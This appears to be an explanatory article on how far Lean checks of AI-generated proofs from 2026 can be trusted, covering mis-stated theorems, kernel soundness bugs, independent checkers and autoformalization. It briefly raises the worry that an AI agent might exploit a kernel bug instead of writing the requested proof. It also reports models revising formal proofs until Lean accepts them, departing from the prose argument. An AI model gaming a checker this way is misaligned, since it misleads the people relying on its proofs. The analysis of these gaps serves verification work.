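4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Good answers to all four questions are very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that the prose proof often supplied with the code is correct.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard's first example is a faulty statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. With small changes, it looks like this:

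```lean
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, the statement is that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false because ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes zero, and both sides equal 0 when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. Lean still compiles the statement because it checks only that the statement is well formed, not that it is true. Adding the conditions `0 < a` and `0 < b` makes it true.

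Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the writer typed `c < a` instead of `0 < a`. Then aⁿ would already be larger than cⁿ, and a model could prove the "theorem" in a few lines.

Sometimes the Lean code concerns a different result from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model. Lean code came with 290 of the theorems, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those cases (13%) it doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. It seemed to Buzzard that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. He had no reason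 to expect the other papers to fail his tests, but for many of them nobody had yet run all the tests.

Comparing two statements can also be a lot of work, because the meaning of a formal statement depends on every definition it uses, and those definitions use others. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so it fits on one line even though the proof is long. To understand what the theorem means, a reader can ignore everything that appears only in the proof.

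Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's proof of the statement by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

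A machine-checked proof can be evidence that the theorem was stated correctly, because many mistakes would make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. For example, if a theorem said that a list of groups was complete, but a definition accidentally described the wrong group, the list would lack a real one and nobody could prove the theorem. A definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list is harder to detect this way, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

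A description of a machine-checked proof can easily claim more than the proof establishes. *The Footprint Moved*, from the small personal website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. More kernels could not have caught these overstatements, because a kernel checks only the Lean code.

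### Cases that the statement leaves out

A formal statement can also be true and relevant but cover only part of the answer. In one of Yin's experiments, a model had to solve a problem with two answers, 0 and 2, but proposed only 2. The checker substituted 2 into the problem and passed the answer because it worked. It tested for correctness, which means that every proposed answer works, but not for completeness, which means that no answer is missing. Yin calls this the "completeness blind spot".

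Lean can check that particular values are solutions or that they are the only solutions, depending on the statement. The equation x² = 2x has the solutions 0 and 2. A proof of `2 ^ 2 = 2 * 2` shows only that 2 is a solution, while a proof of `x ^ 2 = 2 * x ↔ x = 0 ∨ x = 2` shows that 0 and 2 are the only solutions. A model that tried to prove a version listing only 2 would fail, because 0 is a counterexample.

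Lean catches a missing case if the statement covers all cases, but whoever writes the statement decides whether it does. Yin's example is Safe, a system that checks each step of a model's reasoning in Lean. A language model writes the formal statements for Safe, so every step can pass even if the model forgot a case.

Yin's experiments are small. On a set of 20 problems, his checking system got between 13 and 16 right in each of three runs, while the same kind of model without the system got all 20 every time. The experiments show how a checker can miss an omission, but not how often this happens in serious work.

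The same gap exists in verified software. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (Liang, 2026) describes a compression library with a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing any file under 1 GiB returns the original. A test with 105 million automatically generated inputs found two faults that the theorem did not cover. One was a way to stall the program through an archive reader, for which nobody had proved anything. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need. The tester, kirancodes, identifies the runtime fault in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

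### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running Lean on all its files and getting no errors. This is usually routine, but AI-written projects can be enormous. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, he put the code in a sandbox because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

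Formal proofs are becoming harder to recheck as projects grow. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and acknowledges that the current way of rechecking proofs with outside kernels does not scale to projects of this size. In principle anyone can check a formal proof, but if that takes a very large computer, most people will have to rely on the few who have done it.

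Code that compiles today may also fail under a later version of Lean. When Artificial Wasteland tried its 26 files with the newest release, two of them no longer compiled.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A file can compile without proving its theorem. The placeholder `sorry` is one way for this to happen, although Lean gives a warning. Another is an extra *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof:

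```lean
axiom shortcut : FermatStatement

theorem fermat : FermatStatement := shortcut
```

Lean accepts both lines, even though `FermatStatement`, as defined above, is false. The command `#print axioms fermat` reveals the problem by listing `shortcut` among the theorem's assumptions. Most of Mathlib relies on at most three standard axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another concerns the grouping of equivalent objects, and the third allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection.

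Lean's manual recommends the blue check marks that appear beside a theorem in an editor for everyday use, but not for code that might be written to mislead. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why. The company got the check marks to appear beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem by exploiting a bug in a function for cutting up text, although the kernel itself was sound.

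For untrusted proofs, the Lean manual recommends a tool called Comparator. The user supplies the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks whether the model's solution, in a separate file, proves that statement using only those axioms. It can optionally run a second, independent kernel as well.

With this procedure, a user can answer Buzzard's third question without relying on the model's own files to show what they prove, but can't answer his first. If the user's statement omits the condition that a and b are positive, Comparator will check for a proof of the faulty version.

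### Does the proof rely on a kernel bug?

A *soundness bug* in a kernel is a fault that lets it accept an invalid proof. One such bug can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Keeping the kernel small reduces the amount of code that must be free of such bugs.

For years this seemed to work well. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. In 2026, however, AI models became much better at finding bugs in software, including in Lean 4. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding a kernel bug in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so Comparator's users were safe.

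The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry` and passed the kernel, but it was invalid.

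de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had gone wrong. The kernel simplifies certain complicated type definitions before checking them. Some parts of a definition could disappear during this step without being checked, and an invalid expression could hide there. Lean's normal front end would have caught the expression, but Kumar's code sent the definition straight to the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

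Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator alone did not protect against this bug. An outdated copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, did not protect against it either. nanoda didn't share the official kernel's bug, but the week-old version that accepted the disproof had a different one, which made it wrongly accept the expression that the official kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

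The case started an argument about whether second kernels are worth having. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no independent checker that had caught a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. He also criticized Lean for storing complete proof terms, which use a lot of memory. In an older design by Robin Milner, only a protected part of the program can create theorems, so the program doesn't need to store proofs. Paulson argues that systems that store proofs tend to put too much into the kernel.

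De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, did give some evidence in favor of independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they don't show that independent checkers have caught errors in proofs people wanted to use. De Moura also defends proof terms because they let a separate program recheck a proof in isolation.

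Extra kernels help most when they don't share code. lean4lean, a third kernel, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design, whereas the Collatz proof needed a second, unrelated bug to get past nanoda. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept. By December 2026 it included 36 checkers.

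Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical. Breitner had not yet seen an agent try it without explicit instructions. Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to trigger bugs like the one in the Collatz case, which required code that bypassed Lean's front end.

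### A checker with its own proof

Breitner wanted a checker that came with a proof that it would never accept a false theorem. His first attempt justified every step in set theory while it ran, but this was too slow. His next attempt, *con-leche*, has one proof that covers every run. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

De Moura says that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means we can interpret Lean's types as sets so that every accepted theorem becomes a true statement about those sets. A contradiction can't be true of any sets, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. The extra assurance doesn't make checking slower, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight parallel threads.

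This guarantee still depends on assumptions. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The software that compiles and runs con-leche could also contain bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both the Rust version, *con-ron*, and the original.

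The assumption about set theory is close to what mathematicians already accept. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as a system that adds one assumption to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The added assumption is that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinities too large for ZFC to prove that they exist.

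Since October 2026, Lean has included a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four other kernels, including con-leche and con-ron. Running several independent checks is now practical even for some very large proofs. When a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Sutherland (2026) reported within a day, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean had all accepted it.

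### Does the formal proof support the prose proof?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and published a prose paper and Lean code. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* gives the formal result that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and smooth external forces for which no smooth solution lasts forever. The version for unbounded space rules out only smooth solutions with bounded energy.

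Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that this code doesn't verify the paper's proof. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, the theorem already has a faithful formal statement, and the AI has to produce any Lean proof of it, using the prose proof as a guide. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text, preserving the meaning of every definition, statement and argument. Lean can confirm that the AI has succeeded at the first task, but not the second.

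Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show that the prose argument it was meant to formalize is correct. In one exercise, GPT-6 Astra received a faulty prose proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

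A model may also replace a correct argument with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a valid proof about symmetric matrices that began by changing coordinates to simplify the matrix. The model's Lean proof skipped this step and used the symmetry directly. Both outcomes can be expected when a model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, because Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the prose. If the prose proof is wrong, the model has to depart from it to get its code accepted.

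Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes project. The first concerns Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the lemma requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires bounds on m + 5. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. In the paper, the terms shrink about as fast as 1/|k|³, which is enough to make the sum finite. In the Lean proof, they shrink about as fast as 1/|k|⁴, which requires a bound on one more derivative of the input.

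The second difference occurs in a proof that two solutions must be identical. Both versions estimate the effect of pressure within a region of radius R. The paper's bound uses only the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also uses how steeply that difference changes from place to place. The two bounds are also proved differently, and neither simply replaces the other.

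These differences don't make the theorem wrong, and no one has shown that they are errors in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. Lean accepted the complete formal proof, so the intermediate bounds in that proof were good enough for the final result. The paper's stronger bounds have not been checked this way and still need ordinary peer review.

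This matters because mathematicians often read a proof to learn methods they can reuse. Someone who applied the paper's four-derivative bound to another problem would be relying on a result that the cited Lean code doesn't prove. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into prose wouldn't fully solve this, because someone would have to check the translation too.

### What a worst-case result means in practice

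Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook author with a computer program that lists polynomial equations, each containing a number n and several unknowns. The author picks one equation and defines N as the smallest n for which it has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

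The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. For the equation x + y = n, there is no such N, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A translator might miss this and define N using Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, which returns 0 if the set is empty. Then N is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts the proof of the textbook's remark, even though the textbook failed to define the number the remark is about.

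To avoid this mistake for every equation, a translator would have to determine whether N exists. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether some n leaves an equation without a solution is harder still. Even a machine that could solve the *halting problem*, which is to predict whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, could not do it for every equation. Bastounis and colleagues show that more complicated examples can exceed any fixed level of difficulty, and conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

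This worst-case result rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every possible text, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in real texts. The halting problem is also unsolvable in general, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. Human translators have no general method for deciding whether N exists either.

A cautious translator could often avoid the problem by stating separately that N exists and leaving that claim unproved. Some translations would then be unfinished, but the gap would be visible. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would sometimes have to return "I don't know." They criticize current systems for repeatedly guessing until Lean accepts something.

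Undecidability doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes differences either, because anyone who compares the right lines can see that one bound uses m + 4 and the other m + 5. GPT-6 Astra described each difference after about three minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it which passage to look at, and they found checking the differences by hand delicate and very time-consuming.

The best evidence of problems in ordinary practice comes from Meta's translation of 26 textbooks into Lean, which Meta reported had produced about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined some of the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and he could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the book on algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved what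 Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else.

These are individual users' judgments of particular books, not an audit of the whole collection. But Meta had tested the translations' faithfulness mainly by having other AI models review them, and those reviews missed errors that human experts noticed quickly.

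## How AI proofs of 2026 were produced and checked

During 2026, language models began proving many theorems that nobody had proved before, faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. A finished theorem can be equally trustworthy whether the model had access to a checker such as Lean during the search or Lean was used only afterwards, but the timing affects what the proof shows about the model. A correct proof that the model finished in prose before Lean was used is evidence that the model can reason without a checker, while a proof found with access to Lean is evidence about the model and Lean working together.

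### Hundreds of results from single prompts

Around the start of August, OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. One was the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit on how tightly equal spheres can be packed in high dimensions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, people prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model converted every proof into Lean. OpenAI said each successful solution cost about $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it had spent that much on without success, so the published results don't show how often the model succeeds.

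OpenAI gave more information about its larger October 6 release, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results each came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

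The 9% is only a rough success rate, because some results are partial and some may be wrong. It is still strong evidence that the model can find new arguments with little human guidance. It is weaker evidence about whether the model can judge its own work, because the count doesn't show whether the model reported failure on the other problems or wrote faulty proofs that someone had to filter out.

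Lean seems to have been used late or not at all for many of these results. By Xena Project's count, only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them. The model must therefore have finished most of the papers without a complete formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

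The later Lean proofs don't fully settle how well the model reasoned in prose, because an AI can repair a faulty argument while formalizing it, as GPT-6 Astra did in the exercise by Bastounis and colleagues.

### Why three withdrawals give no error rate

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two.

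Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that figure counts only the errors people found within a day. On October 7 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. If readers had carefully examined 40 of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, three faulty papers would suggest an error rate of 7.5%. If they had examined all 400, the rate would be below 1%. The number of withdrawals doesn't show how many papers readers examined. It also counts a single mistake three times, because two of the papers depended on the same construction.

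This one incident is also weak evidence about the value of Lean. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a random error was more likely than not to fall in that group anyway. Six weeks later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. This is better evidence, but it concerns the theorems and not the written arguments, because authors have less reason to withdraw a paper with a faulty argument if they also have a Lean proof of its theorem.

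### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the most important results in the October release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A *unique game* is a set of constraints on pairs of variables, in which the value of either variable determines the other. For example, each variable could be an hour on a 12-hour clock, with constraints such as "y is three hours after x".

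If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing an hour for one variable, working out the others from the constraints, and trying a different hour if they conflict. This method fails when even a few constraints are inconsistent, because it doesn't show which ones to ignore. According to the conjecture, if the variables have enough possible values, it is *NP-hard* to distinguish games where 99% of the constraints can hold at once from games where at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Aaronson explains that, if the conjecture is true, it is also NP-hard to improve even slightly on a standard approximation method for many other problems.

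People had worked on Khot's Unique Games Conjecture for years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumors of an AI proof led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own.

OpenAI released both a paper and a Lean version of the proof. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years, yet she found much of the paper unclear and complained of "name dropping of previous work". When Aaronson wrote that he was "pretty sure" the proof was right, he pointed to the Lean certificate. The paper gave experts a starting point, but at first it did little to establish that the theorem was true.

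### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number x greater than 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes below one million. The actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the difference between the actual and expected counts never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of one million.

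On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalized version of it, which he had produced with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper explaining the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over several months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from single prompts.

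Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have solved the problem without Alpöge's guidance. The history shows that Alpöge contributed a great deal, but we can't tell from a joint success what Claude would have achieved alone. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of unaided ability than OpenAI's single-prompt results. Claude probably also used Lean well before the end, since it could hardly have written millions of lines that compile without running the compiler.

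Trust in the theorem doesn't depend on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The statement was in Mathlib before the proof appeared and, as Sutherland shows, is only a few lines long.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s, a number with a real and an imaginary part. The definition used here states the hypothesis as the claim that whenever the function equals zero, the real part of s is ½. It excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the zeros are already known, and s = 1, where the function has no ordinary value. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed this definition, so nobody had to inspect thousands of new lines to find out what the theorem meant.

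A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The independent checkers ran on this export, a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains the proof but none of the code that built it. Malicious code in the original files therefore could not interfere with the checkers.

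One checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit in five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped to check an Anthropic proof. This matters much less than it would in a prose review, because the verdicts come from fixed programs that other people can run.

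### Making the proof shorter and easier to read

The first version was far longer than necessary. Alpöge initially said a written account ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a much shorter Lean proof on November 25. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this version and a guide to the original that he wrote with three AI tools:

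| Version | Length |
|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | about 17 million lines |
| Shorter Lean proof, readable edition | about 300,000 lines |
| Shorter Lean proof, compact edition | about 76,000 lines |
| Rubinstein's guide (unfinished) | 265 pages |

The compact edition is less than 1/200 the length of the original. If a long prose proof were shortened this much, experts would normally have to review it again from the beginning. Here, the checkers could confirm within hours that the new code proved the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it.

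Rubinstein's guide explains only part of the argument in ordinary mathematical language. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims but does not fully prove any of them, and readers have to rely on Lean for the rest.

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

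The reported problems are not confirmed errors, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Masullo considered the draft far from ready. But the case suggests that models can already help readers find weak points in research-level prose. It also shows how much a proof's form affects checking, since programs established the correctness of 17 million lines of Lean in about a day, while 940 pages of prose had no comparable test.

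### Proofs about software

Models have also used formal proof to check programs. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with a partner called Theorem. Earlier work of this kind was slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

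In some cases Claude found and patched bugs before completing the proof. This is a practical benefit of working with a checker, because nobody can prove a program free of a bug it still has. After such a patch, the finished proof may apply to the patched library but not to the version people were already using.

Each proof covers a particular property under particular conditions. For one library for RISC-V computer chips, Claude proved that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The guarantee applies only when the program runs a single thread, or one sequence of instructions at a time. This is a much stronger result than ordinary testing gives, because testing tries only some of the possible inputs. But it doesn't establish that the library gives correct answers, since a program that always returned zero could satisfy the same theorem. As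 the faults in the proved compression library showed, proved software can still have bugs in the parts or behavior its theorem doesn't cover.

### Using Lean to check one's own papers

Taylor (2026), a mathematician with little programming experience, writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that he took a Lean course in the fall of 2025 and was probably the worst student in the class. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested having language models formalize their papers, and within a month they had two joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen mathematicians in their field have since done the same.

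Taylor lets a model write the Lean code with little guidance when he wants to know quickly whether a theorem is right, but he guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to explore the structure of a proof. He estimates that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to confirm that the formal versions of his papers were correct.

Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has accepted one part, he can treat it as a checkpoint and try riskier ideas in the others.

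This arrangement avoids some of the difficulties of the Riemann proof. The author already understands the argument and knows what the theorem should mean, so he is well placed to notice a mistranslation. But the Lean proof may differ from the published one, as in the Navier–Stokes project. Taylor's account also describes the experience of only one enthusiastic group and doesn't measure how many errors the method catches.

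### Is a checked proof enough?

Mathematicians can be uneasy about these proofs without doubting the theorems. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), says he believes results that Lean has verified. But he calls this belief an appeal to authority and says he will not *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He also objects to treating problems as solved on the day a company releases the papers.

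Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a skeptic who resists it. He accepts that Lean mechanizes the skeptic's role, but considers a certificate an unsatisfying substitute for human skepticism. One of his examples is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. A person who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one, an insight they wouldn't get from a message that Lean has accepted the proof.

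Mathematicians relied on authority long before AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups as one that no human had fully understood. Trusting Lean has an advantage over trusting an expert, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. However, mathematicians had worked out and written the individual parts of the classification, whereas an AI can produce a valid argument before anyone understands even its main ideas.

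Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces the disagreement to what mathematicians mean by "proof". David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, where each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the sequence. Nesterov points out that mathematicians adopted this definition in principle but didn't write their papers that way, so they could praise the certainty of formal proof while reading and judging informal arguments. He compares this to software, where people readily use a chess program even though nobody can explain how its network chooses moves.

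Aaronson bet that the Riemann proof would stand, but he expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves. He thinks that will probably take years.

Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. The best digested is a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down in finite time with no external force. It has both a human-readable paper and a Lean version. The second is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. It has a clear strategy, which is to find an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby, but the paper still needs proper writing. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis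 proof comes last because it existed only in Lean, though Tao notes that mathematicians can ask its human author for help.

People did much of the work of making an earlier result about fluids understandable. In September, Tao (2026) described how Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had spent weeks putting arguments developed with significant AI input into an acceptable form. The arguments were also written in Lean, but Tao learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster over the phone.

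Tao's larger concern is that the form of a solution can make further progress harder. Earlier that month, Tao (2026) had used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids, so a proof would have little direct effect on their work. He worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of new mathematics.

In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (2026) reports a common view among mathematicians that new proofs served as a proxy for human understanding. He argues that the proxy loses value when machines can produce proofs without that understanding. He wants universities to give original explanations the kind of credit they have traditionally given to proofs of open problems.

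Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis as a step in other proofs, but because the explanation is missing, anyone who hopes to apply the proof's methods to a different problem first has to work out what those methods are.
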